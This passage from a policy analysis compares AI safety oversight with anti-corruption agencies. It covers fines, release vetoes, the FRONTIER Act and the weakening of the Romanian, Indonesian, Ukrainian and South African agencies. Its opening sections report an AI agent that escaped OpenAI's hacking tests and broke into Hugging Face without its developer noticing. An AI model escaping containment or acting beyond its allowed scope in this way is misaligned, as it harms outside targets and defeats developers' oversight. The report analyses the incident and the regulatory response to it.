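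Whoever both writes and interprets an unclear rule will usually interpret it in their own favour. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The law lets companies choose and change their own rules, as long as they follow them and tell the truth.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the same question about a more serious promise. In its framework, OpenAI said that if a model reached the "critical" level, the company would halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. A model could reach that level by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target with only a general goal and no human guidance. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune later that month that several safety experts thought the models in the incident met this description. Two of them, Johnston and Nathan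 Calvin of Encode, lead or work for groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, so they were hardly neutral. Johnston also pointed out an ambiguity in OpenAI's favour, because another part of the definition covers security flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report.

In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the critical level for Astra, a model that had not taken part in the attack, and described stricter security controls for its continued development. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching the limits in the old one, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating. OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview* states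 that the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions.

OpenAI may have kept its promise, which allowed development to continue once the company had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the standard, rated its own model and decided the safeguards were good enough. An outside assessor with access to the records could have checked whether development paused until the safeguards were ready.

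### What state attorneys general did

The Hugging Face incident had legal consequences that the earlier disputes did not. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 3 August. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned of court sanctions if it failed to (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They noted that OpenAI had not known its agent had escaped until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. They also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely.

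That request had no court order behind it, and complying might have had a drawback, because a developer that stops testing its models for hacking ability will know less about how dangerous they are. A narrower demand, such as better isolation and constant monitoring during the tests, would have dealt with the immediate problem without this drawback.

California went further when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Around the same time, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

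Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he blames the hack on a lack of safeguards. The suit also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No court has tested the accusations yet, and a final judgment could take years. Laws on public nuisance and deception long predate any AI law. Prosecutors who can use them do not have to wait for Congress, but a court will have to decide how they apply to a model that escaped from a test.

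OpenAI's public position also changed around the time of the incident. The company had lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called for the law to go further, according to Fortune (2026). One expert thought stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors. Both motives are plausible, and a stricter law could be useful whichever was stronger.

### Fines compared with revenue

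Most of the fines available to AI regulators are small for a large developer. The table applies them to an imaginary developer with $20 billion of annual revenue, roughly the rate OpenAI reported at the end of 2025. The leading developers have grown since then, so the fixed fines are now an even smaller share of their revenue.

| Regime | Largest fine | Share of $20 billion | Power to stop a release |
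|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | 0% | None |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005% to 0.015% | None |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violations | $1 million per violation per day | 1.8% if one violation lasts a year | None |
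| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 18% if one violation lasts a year | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model |

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases the penalty on the severity of the violation and allows only the state attorney general to sue for it. It does not define what counts as one violation. If a developer skipped the same promised test for five models, the state could argue for five fines and the developer for one. Even five fines would total only 0.025% of the imaginary company's revenue.

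A legislature setting a fine has to compare it with what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose the imaginary developer expects a new model to add 10% to its revenue, or $2 billion a year. Each day of delay costs it about $5.5 million in sales. A single $1 million fine would cost less than five hours of waiting. A fine of $1 million a day would still cost less than delay, but $10 million a day would cost more. Sales are not profit, and a lawsuit can also damage a company's reputation, so a real developer might wait even if the fine were small. But a legislature that wants to deter early releases with a daily fine should set it above the daily gain.

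The FRONTIER Act also has a gap between findings and penalties. A developer that ignored its own framework could face the daily fine. If an IVO found that the framework was inadequate, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do in response. The IVO would then give an opinion on whether those steps were enough, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the result. The bill sets no fine for a developer that gets an unfavourable opinion and carries on. It calls for regulations on when corrective action is mandatory, but this is in a passage about licensing IVOs, so it is unclear whether the regulations could bind developers. As written, a very large developer might risk a heavier fine for submitting its response late than for having poor safeguards.

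### Who can delay a release

For most models, the company decides whether to delay a release. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. A safety committee of the board can also halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments about this committee in October 2025, when OpenAI needed their agreement to restructure. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) describes concessions that Bonta won to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". He could bargain for them because OpenAI needed his agreement, and he will not often have that advantage.

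Government testers such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute can warn a developer but cannot stop it. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's later amendments removed the ban. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to restrict a model or take it off the market. U.S. House members introduced a "kill switch" bill in the same week that OpenAI disclosed the hack. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

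The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed American proposal. It would work as follows:

1. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.
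3. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most.
4. The Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, renewable if new findings showed that the danger remained.
5. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which would have to hear the case quickly.

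Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by releasing a copy under a new name.

The power could be used only if a danger was present or impending and met the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified, even though a model had escaped its developer's control. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic supporter of the bill, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Such rules would apply without proof that a catastrophe was close.

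### Would a veto cost too much?

Opponents of a government veto can point out that patients, businesses and researchers have to wait for a useful model, even in the many cases where it would have caused no harm. A country that delays its own developers may also help foreign competitors that take less care. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its promise to pause. A veto that covers every developer selling in a large market partly addresses this problem, because no company falls behind its domestic rivals by obeying. However, it does not bind a foreign company that sells only elsewhere.

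Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on a comparison:

chance of disaster × share of that chance removed by the delay × damage > cost of the delay

Suppose a month's delay costs a developer and its users $500 million and would halve the chance of a disaster. If the chance without the delay is 1%, the delay pays for itself only if the disaster would cause at least $100 billion of damage. If the chance is 10%, damage of $10 billion is enough. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real chances with much confidence. The example still suggests that a month's delay would be hard to justify for every new model, but could easily be worth the money for the few with strong evidence of danger. A partial restriction, such as releasing a model without its most dangerous hacking abilities, would cost less.

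Political abuse is the more worrying objection. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act without the agreement of the Under Secretary, who leads the technical work. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it, so a Secretary could delay a disfavoured company's launch for up to six weeks on thin evidence. The bill limits this by requiring notice to Congress within three days and forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts. It has no equivalent remedy if the Secretary fails to act on a serious warning about a favoured company. Requiring the Secretary to publish reasons for refusing to act on an IVO's referral would at least make that choice visible.

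## Dismissal, weakening and abolition of agencies

An overseer keeps its powers only as long as politicians allow, and agencies are often safest while they are ineffective. Many governments set up an anti-corruption agency to satisfy voters or foreign lenders, and it poses little threat to them while it pursues minor officials. Once it investigates a minister or a friend of the president, that person has a strong reason to stop it before a trial begins, and can usually find allies among colleagues who expect to be investigated next. Each member of the public loses only a little from a weaker agency, and may not notice a technical amendment to its law.

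The threat to Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC) came from the police, and the governor gave up old cases in a 1977 amnesty to save the agency. More often, the threat to an anti-corruption agency comes from the government itself. Restricting the agency's budget is the least visible method. Governments have also dismissed an agency's head, changed the rules for its staff and investigations, put it under a loyal official, or abolished it.

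Some changes to agencies are justified, because agencies can abuse their powers and a legislature has to be able to amend the law. Independent reviewers' views help in judging whether a change is justified. In Romania, Indonesia and South Africa, official reviewers disagreed with important parts of the authorities' actions. Ukraine's parliament acted too quickly for anyone to hold a review.

### Removing the head: Romania

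The Jakarta Principles recommend secure tenure for an agency's head. Laura Codruța Kövesi, who had led Romania's National Anticorruption Directorate since 2013, seemed to have it, because her second three-year term ran until May 2019. Her investigations of ministers put her in direct conflict with the Social Democratic Party, according to bne IntelliNews' *ECHR rules in favour of Romania's sacked anti-corruption chief*.

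The party formed a government in January 2017, while its leader, Liviu Dragnea, was on trial over an alleged loss to the state of about €24,000. Within weeks the government issued an emergency ordinance that decriminalised some abuse of office that caused less than about €44,000 in damage. It withdrew the ordinance after huge protests, but Kövesi's directorate had already begun investigating how ministers had adopted it.

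In February 2018 the justice minister proposed removing Kövesi. His case had some substance, because the Constitutional Court had ruled that the directorate had no authority to investigate the ordinance's adoption and had criticised her for refusing to appear before a parliamentary inquiry. But he also spent twelve pages of his report on her public statements, many of them about the government's legal reforms.

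The minister had to consult the council that manages judges and prosecutors. Kövesi received her summons on the day of the hearing, yet the council rejected the proposal to remove her. It found no evidence of poor management and noted that she could not have known how the court would later interpret the law. President Klaus Iohannis then refused to sign the removal decree.

The prime minister took the dispute to the Constitutional Court, which ordered Iohannis to sign, with three of its nine judges dissenting. The court held that the council's opinion was only advisory and that the president could check only whether the minister had followed the procedure. Ordinary courts could check little more than the procedure. Kövesi had a fixed term and two apparent safeguards, but nobody with the power to stop her removal could examine whether the minister's reasons were true. She lost her post on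 9 July 2018, ten months early.

In *Kövesi v. Romania* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated Kövesi's rights by denying her an effective way to challenge her dismissal in court and by punishing her for professional opinions on a matter of public interest. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *European Court of Human Rights Decision Upholds Prosecutorial Independence* (2020) describes the ruling as the first to establish that a government cannot remove chief prosecutors without independent judicial review. The group had made a submission in the case, so it was not a neutral observer.

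The judgment came 22 months after the dismissal and did not return Kövesi to her job, but it did help her successors. The Council of Europe's *Kövesi v. Romania* reports that a 2022 Romanian law allows prosecutors to challenge their removal in court and protects their right to return if they win.

Kövesi became the first European Chief Prosecutor in 2019, with a single seven-year term that ran until autumn 2026. Only the European Union's Court of Justice could dismiss her, at the request of the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission. Her protection was much stronger than it had been in Romania, because politicians who wanted to dismiss her would have had to persuade judges that she was unfit or had committed serious misconduct.

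### Changing the staff and the rules: Indonesia

Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) survived several attacks on its leaders. In 2009 the police detained two of its deputy chairmen after a dispute over wiretapping. In 2015 they accused its chairman and a deputy chairman of crimes after the KPK named a police general as a suspect. Both episodes provoked a public outcry, and the attorney general dropped the charges in the second.

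In September 2019, Indonesia's parliament and President Joko Widodo's government amended the law governing the Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK). The new law moved the commission into the executive branch, turned its staff into civil servants, and created a supervisory council whose permission investigators needed for wiretaps, searches and seizures. Supporters of the law wanted tighter supervision and more emphasis on prevention. Students protested in many cities and asked Widodo to cancel the law by decree, but he did not.

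The KPK's main protection was an ordinary statute, which the government and parliament could rewrite together. The Constitutional Court undid some of the damage in May 2021. According to The Jakarta Post's *KPK may lose investigators who failed civil exam* (2021), it struck down the requirement that investigators get the council's permission for wiretaps, raids and seizures, so they only had to inform the council. But the court upheld the change in employment status.

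The KPK soon lost some of its best-known investigators as a result of that change. Its chairman, Firli Bahuri, had signed a regulation requiring staff to take a civics test before they could become civil servants. CMI's *An administrative war at the KPK* reports that 75 of more than 1,300 employees failed. The staff union had warned that managers could use the test to remove people handling sensitive cases. According to the Lowy Institute's *Hobbling Indonesia's anti-corruption body*, the KPK announced that 24 of the 75 could have further training and that it would dismiss the other 51.

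President Widodo cautioned against dismissing people for failing the civics test, according to Transparency International's *Dismissals, controversial civics test further weaken Indonesia's anti-corruption agency KPK*. The national ombudsman found that the 2019 law did not mention the test and that officials had backdated two agreements on running it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Ombudsman finds KPK employee dismissal marred with mismanagement* (2021). The KPK still dismissed 57 people, including Novel Baswedan, an investigator who had survived an acid attack. BenarNews' *Sacked Employees of Indonesia's Anti-Graft Agency Bid Farewell* (2021) reports that he and six other dismissed investigators had worked on major cases against senior politicians and police generals.

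The figures for the KPK's work clearly fell after 2019, then recovered. In a sting operation, investigators catch a suspect in the act, often of taking a bribe.

| Period | Cases investigated per year | Sting operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 99 to 200 | 17 to 30 per year |
| 2020–2022 | 91 to 120 | 6 to 10 per year |
| 2023 | 161 | 3 in the first half |
| 2025 | No comparable figure | 11 |
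| January to September 2026 | No comparable figure | 21 |

KPK investigations fell by about a quarter, from an average of 141 cases a year in the first period to 106 in the second (Meilasari-Sugiana, Endro and Negara, *Corruption Eradication in Indonesia*, 2024). Stings fell more steeply, based on figures up to 2023 (Databoks, *Is the KPK's OTT performance under Firli Bahuri decreasing*). The pandemic explains some of both declines. According to Databoks, the KPK also carried out no more than ten stings in any year before 2016, so comparing the later years only with 2016–2019 exaggerates how unusual they were.

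Public trust in the KPK also fell, from 83.1% in 2017 to 72.7% in 2022, according to a survey that Meilasari-Sugiana and colleagues cite. In 2023 Firli was accused of extorting money from a minister.

The recovery in KPK stings is harder to explain if the 2019 law alone caused the decline. *KPK Presents 2025 Enforcement Work* (VOI, 2025) reports 11 stings for that year, and *KPK 21 Kali OTT dalam 10 Bulan Sepanjang 2026* (Aryodamar, 2026) counts 21 in the first nine months of 2026. By then the KPK had new leaders and had recovered its power to wiretap without permission. President Prabowo Subianto, who took office in October 2024, had also called for stronger oversight bodies, according to *Indonesia's KPK reviews needs after Prabowo anti-graft push* (Antara News, 2026). But 13 of the 21 stings caught heads of local governments. An agency can be very active against local leaders and still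 avoid the president's allies, so the rebound is weak evidence of independence.

The KPK remains part of the executive branch. In February 2026 Widodo agreed that Indonesia should restore the old law, and blamed parliament for changing it. Politicians from several parties replied that his government had helped to draft the revision (Dirgantara and Prabowo, 2026, *Political parties refute Jokowi's claim about 2019 KPK Law revisions*). Widodo had not signed the revision, but Indonesian bills become law after 30 days without a signature. In October 2025, former employees were still seeking their test results and reinstatement (VOI, *Former KPK Employee Urges BKN To Open TWK Results At KIP Trial*).

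The government may now change the definition of corruption as well. *Government weighs changing corruption law to boost investment climate* (Lai, 2026) reported in October that the government was considering a clearer definition of financial losses to the state. Investors could benefit from greater certainty, but a narrow definition would also prevent the KPK from pursuing some conduct, even with no change to the agency itself.

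### Putting the agency under a loyal official: Ukraine

The attack on Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau, NABU, took much less time. In June 2025 NABU accused a deputy prime minister of abuse of office. On 21 July the security service and other agencies searched the homes of NABU staff, alleging that some had links to Russia. The next day parliament added clauses to an unrelated bill about missing persons and passed it with 263 votes. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it that evening.

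The law gave the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates and parliament approves, control over NABU and the specialised anti-corruption prosecutors. He could read their files, give investigators binding instructions, transfer cases to other agencies and close cases against senior officials. NABU would have kept its name, staff and budget, but a suspect with friends in the government would have needed to persuade only the prosecutor general to stop a case.

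Zelensky argued that the agencies had to be cleared of Russian influence and that some cases had dragged on for years. Infiltration is a serious risk in wartime, and critics had other complaints about the agencies' powers. But suspecting a few people of spying would justify investigating them, not giving the prosecutor general control over every case.

Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities, the first large demonstrations against the government since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The European Commission demanded an explanation, and European leaders warned that the law endangered Ukraine's application to join the European Union. The Commission was also holding back about €1.5 billion of aid because Ukraine had missed several reform targets. It did not present this as a penalty for the new law, but losing access to the aid reminded Ukrainian politicians how much they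 depended on European money.

Zelensky soon proposed a bill to restore the agencies' independence. Parliament passed it on 31 July by 331 votes to none, nine days after approving the original law. Protesters and foreign governments stopped the takeover, which the statute and the specialised court had not prevented. It is hard to separate the protesters' influence from that of foreign governments because they acted at the same time.

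In November 2025, with its independence restored, NABU disclosed an investigation into an alleged US$100 million kickback scheme around the state nuclear power company. One suspect was a former business partner of Zelensky. Two ministers lost their posts, and Zelensky's chief of staff resigned after investigators searched his home. In February 2026 NABU detained one of those ministers as he tried to leave the country. The investigation had been under way for about 11 months when parliament passed the July law, so the prosecutor general could have read the file during those nine days. This does not show that Zelensky wanted to protect anyone, but it does show that the law put a major investigation at risk.

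### Abolition: South Africa

South Africa's Directorate of Special Operations, known as the Scorpions, combined investigators and prosecutors inside the National Prosecuting Authority. It began work in 2001 and investigated some of the country's most powerful people, including national police commissioner Jackie Selebi and former deputy president Jacob Zuma.

The police resented the Scorpions, and critics accused the unit of leaking to the press and gathering intelligence unlawfully. In 2005 President Thabo Mbeki asked a judge, Sisi Khampepe, to examine the unit's future. She found that it had an unhealthy relationship with the police and recommended some changes, but concluded that the Scorpions should stay where they were. The cabinet accepted that conclusion in principle in June 2006.

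At its conference in December 2007, the ruling African National Congress (ANC) elected Zuma as its leader and called for the Scorpions to be dissolved. Prosecutors charged Zuma with corruption later that month. Parliament passed the laws abolishing the unit in October 2008, according to the timeline in the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *ConCourt on the Hawks* (2011). Prosecutors dropped the charges against Zuma in April 2009, weeks before he became president, but revived them years later.

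Unlike Ukraine's parliament, South Africa's spent months on the legislation to abolish the Scorpions. A committee chairman told the court that more than 7,200 people had taken part in provincial hearings. A slow procedure gives opponents time to organise, but it did not save the Scorpions once a party with a large majority had decided to abolish them.

A businessman, Hugh Glenister, challenged the laws twice. The first time, the Constitutional Court refused to intervene while parliament was still considering them. In 2011 it ruled by five votes to four that the constitution obliged the state to maintain an adequately independent anti-corruption body. According to the court's summary, *Hugh Glenister v President of the Republic of South Africa & Others* (2011), the majority relied partly on international agreements that parliament had approved. These included the UN Convention against Corruption,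 so the convention's rather vague promise of independence gained legal force in South Africa.

The Scorpions' replacement, a police unit called the Hawks, failed the test. A committee of ministers could set policy guidelines for it, and its members lacked secure jobs and pay. The court gave parliament 18 months to correct the law. The four dissenting judges thought the constitution left the choice of institution to the government and that the Hawks already had adequate safeguards. All nine judges agreed that the constitution did not require a unit inside the prosecuting authority, so the Scorpions did not return.

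Parliament amended the law in 2012, and Glenister and a campaign group went back to court. In 2014 the Constitutional Court of South Africa struck down further provisions, including some that gave the police minister too much power over the head of the Hawks. A month later the minister suspended that head, Anwa Dramat. Another court ruled the suspension unlawful, but an official who wins in court may still have to work with the minister who tried to remove him, and Dramat left in 2015.

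In 2024 parliament made a new Investigating Directorate Against Corruption a permanent part of the National Prosecuting Authority, which partly restores the Scorpions' model. An ordinary majority could abolish it too, although the 2011 judgment would require an independent body in its place. In 2025 a government advisory council recommended a new independent anti-corruption body.

### Which protections worked

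| Case | Main protection | How the government got past it | What limited or reversed the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 2018 | Fixed term, judicial council's opinion and president's signature | Neither the council nor the president could block the minister | European judgment after 22 months; new law in 2022 |
| Indonesia, 2019 | Ordinary statute | Government and parliament changed it together | Constitutional Court restored some powers after about 20 months |
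| Ukraine, 2025 | Ordinary statute and specialised institutions | Parliament changed the law in a day | Protests and European pressure, within nine days |
| South Africa, 2008–09 | Ordinary statute and a judge's recommendation | The ruling party used its majority | Constitutional Court set a minimum standard after about 26 months |

Courts produced lasting rules, but too late to help the people and cases under attack. One remedy is to keep the agency's head in office until a court has examined the grounds for dismissal. This would occasionally let a bad official stay for a few more months, so the law would need a faster procedure for serious misconduct.

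Public protest can work much faster, but it is unreliable. Protests in Indonesia protected the KPK's leaders from the police but could not stop the 2019 law. Ukraine's protesters were helped by their government's urgent need for European money and its wish to join the European Union. A rich country that needs neither would be harder to influence from outside.

### The US and UK institutes

Government bodies that test AI models have fewer protections than any of these agencies had. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Congress did not pass a law to create it. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the institute's director left the following month.

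On 3 June 2025, 19 months after the US AI Safety Institute was created, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with a single announcement. He said that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government for voluntary testing, assess foreign models and oppose burdensome foreign regulation.

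This was milder than what happened to the Scorpions, and the motive was different. A new administration had another view of AI policy, as elected governments are entitled to, and the institute had not caught anyone in the government doing wrong. CAISI kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers, and some companies may cooperate more readily with a body that presents itself as a partner. But a tester that is also supposed to promote American companies may hesitate to publish a finding that helps their foreign competitors.

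The UK AI Security Institute also began without an act of Parliament, in November 2023, as part of the government's science and technology department. Ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and moved its focus towards crime and national security. In late 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had promised legislation to make the institute more independent, but the government had not introduced a bill to do so by early 2026.

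A statute would make either body harder to abolish, although ordinary statutes did little to protect the KPK and the Scorpions from a determined legislative majority. Protecting an agency's head would be harder in the United States than in most countries. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. A fixed term for CAISI's director would probably face the same problem.

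### From 90 days to 30

Weak legal footing also makes it easy for companies to influence a testing scheme before it starts. An early outline of Trump's 2026 executive order asked developers to give the government access to their models 90 days before release. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony planned for 21 May. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the version he signed on 2 June asked for 30 days and forbade federal agencies to require licences or approval before release. The article reports that the earlier version was dropped after industry complaints of overregulation.

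Trump's own explanation was that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The two explanations are compatible, since companies often make the same argument about China. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order.

A shorter period gives customers a useful model sooner, including security teams that need it to find flaws before attackers do. But evaluators have two-thirds less time to find problems, and the developer has less time to fix them. Even the 90-day period would have been voluntary, so the ban on licences and prior approval may matter more than the shorter period.

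Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute raised a different concern in O'Brien's article. The order lets the head of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify for review, and Londoño feared that the government could use this discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. Without secure independence, a testing body can be too lenient or too harsh depending on whether the government favours the company.

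### Attempts to override state laws

State governments offer some protection against this, because a president cannot rename or close a state attorney general's office. California's attorney general could investigate and sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in without federal permission. Developers that want lighter regulation therefore have a strong reason to want a federal law that overrides state rules.

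In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Forty state attorneys general, many child-safety groups and some Republican governors objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill that autumn, but failed.

Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. The order also put some states at risk of losing federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 remained in force, but the threat of a lawsuit can make other legislatures more cautious.

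Supporters of a single federal law argue that following 50 sets of rules would be expensive, especially for small companies, and that models cross state borders anyway. This is a good argument for replacing state laws with an equally strong federal law, but a much weaker argument for suspending them while Congress decides what to do. The FRONTIER Act would at least replace state safety rules with federal ones, whereas the 2025 moratorium included no comparable federal rules.

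### Industry money in politics

Much of the money in this dispute goes through super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. Its main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who later signed the White House accord. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025. At the start of 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

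Leading the Future supports candidates who favour a single national framework. It argues that a patchwork of state laws would eliminate jobs and let China take the lead. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Opposing one candidate can also influence legislators considering similar bills, because they can see that they might face the same opposition.

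On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement. Anthropic argued that companies building AI have a responsibility to support sensible rules, and that its opponents already had vast resources. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had accused the company of using fear to get regulation that would suit it. A company can sincerely believe in a rule that also burdens its competitors, so the rule should be judged on its merits.

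These sums are large compared with the cost of oversight. Leading the Future's 2025 receipts alone would pay for at least two years of the 90 to 120 supervisors needed to monitor the six companies that signed the accord. But spending does not guarantee success. Technology companies and their investors lobbied for the 2025 moratorium, and only one senator supported it.

### What anchors AI bodies have

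| Protection | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal origin | Commerce Department decision | Ministerial decision | Commission decision, with enforcement powers in the AI Act |
| Head protected by a fixed term | No | No | No |
| Who can reduce its role | President or Commerce Secretary | Ministers | The Commission can reorganise the office, but changing the Act needs the European Parliament and member states |
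| Likely defenders | Members of Congress, security officials and some developers | Members of Parliament, security officials and researchers | European Parliament, some member states and campaign groups |

The AI Office has the strongest legal protection because a change of policy at the Commission would not repeal the AI Act. But it is a department of the Commission, whose leaders can move its staff or decline to use its powers. CAISI and the British institute depend much more on being useful to survive. Security agencies want their expertise, and developers may prefer a familiar federal tester to many state ones. The institutes could lose this support if they began publishing findings that delayed profitable releases.

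None of these bodies has the public following that saved NABU. Ukrainians had watched NABU accuse ministers and judges for years, while few people could name a dangerous model that CAISI had kept off the market. The institutes do much of their work under confidentiality agreements, so their successes may stay secret. The Senate's vote on the moratorium suggests that a broad coalition will defend state AI laws, but its members wanted to protect their own states' powers and the safety of children, and might not defend a small federal testing centre.

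## Checks on the watchdog itself

Governments that attack an anti-corruption agency usually claim to be correcting its abuses, and sometimes the abuses are real. An agency that can search homes, read bank records and publish accusations can also ruin innocent people. *Robust Watchdogs, Toothless Tigers, or Kangaroo Courts?* (Ng and Gray, 2024), a history of Australia's commissions, argues that strong powers and independence have to be balanced with accountability and protection for individuals.

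### How agencies go wrong

Agencies have gone wrong in several ways:

- Unfair damage to reputations: in 2014 the New South Wales ICAC found that Murray Kear, who ran the state's emergency service, had acted corruptly by dismissing a deputy. A magistrate acquitted him of the related criminal charge in 2016, but the commission's finding stayed on the record.
- Selective cases: critics of Nepal's agency complained that it charged civil servants and avoided political leaders, as Gemperle (2021), in *When anti-corruption agencies delegitimize the state*, notes.
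- Abuse of powers: Poland's Central Anticorruption Bureau bought Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone. Researchers later found that someone had used Pegasus in 2019 to hack Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition party's election campaign.
- Conflicts of interest: in Australia's Northern Territory, Ng and Gray report allegations about links between the commission's staff and private investigators who held lucrative contracts with it.
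- Misuse against opponents: in 2005 Nepal's King Gyanendra set up a royal anti-corruption commission, which sidelined the existing agency and pursued his republican adversaries. The Supreme Court later ruled it unconstitutional.

### The ICAC's committees

Hong Kong's ICAC has four advisory committees and a separate committee for complaints about the agency itself. Most of their members are private citizens or legislators.

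| Committee | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Committee on Corruption | Staffing and operating policies, the yearly budget estimates, disciplinary action | Advise the commissioner and raise problems with the Chief Executive |
| Operations Review Committee | Every corruption complaint, investigations lasting over a year, urgent searches that the commissioner authorised, suspects on bail for over six months | Stop the ICAC from quietly dropping a complaint that it could pursue |
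| Corruption Prevention Advisory Committee | Studies of procedures in government and public bodies | Advise on priorities and recommendations |
| Citizens Advisory Committee on Community Relations | Education and publicity programmes | Advise on them |
| ICAC Complaints Committee | Non-criminal complaints against the ICAC and its officers | Review the internal investigation and recommend changes |

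The Operations Review Committee is the most important of these. A commissioner who wanted to protect a friend would have to persuade its members that there was nothing left to investigate. The committee has less influence over cases the ICAC wants to pursue. The main checks on those are the courts and the government's lawyers, who can refuse to prosecute. Since 2006 the ICAC has also needed a judge's permission to intercept phone calls.

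The Chief Executive appoints the committees' members, which makes the committees a doubtful check on an agency that wants to please the Chief Executive. The committees also depend heavily on papers that the ICAC prepares, and ICAC officers carry out the first investigation of most complaints about their colleagues.

### The Timothy Tong affair

Timothy Tong led the ICAC from 2007 to 2012. In 2013, the government's Director of Audit reported that two ICAC dinners had exceeded the official spending limit. Further questions from legislators and journalists revealed that Tong had spent more than HK$220,000 on official gifts and had often entertained officials from mainland China. A Legislative Council committee criticised both the spending and the socialising, which could make people doubt that the ICAC would investigate those officials impartially.

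None of the ICAC's own committees had uncovered the overspending during Tong's five years as commissioner. The Advisory Committee on Corruption considered the yearly budget, but a few expensive dinners do not show up in a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars. The Operations Review Committee read case files and did not review restaurant bills. The Director of Audit could find the overspending because the commissioner did not control which records he saw.

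The ICAC then had to criminally investigate its own former head. In January 2016 the Department of Justice announced it would not prosecute him. The decision may well have been right, because extravagance is not necessarily a crime, but an investigation by another body would have been easier to trust.

### The right to answer

An agency that publishes findings without going to court needs other ways to protect the people it names. In Victoria, the Independent Broad-based Anti-corruption Commission (IBAC) must by law give people a reasonable opportunity to respond to "adverse material" before it criticises them in a special report, and must set out their response fairly there.

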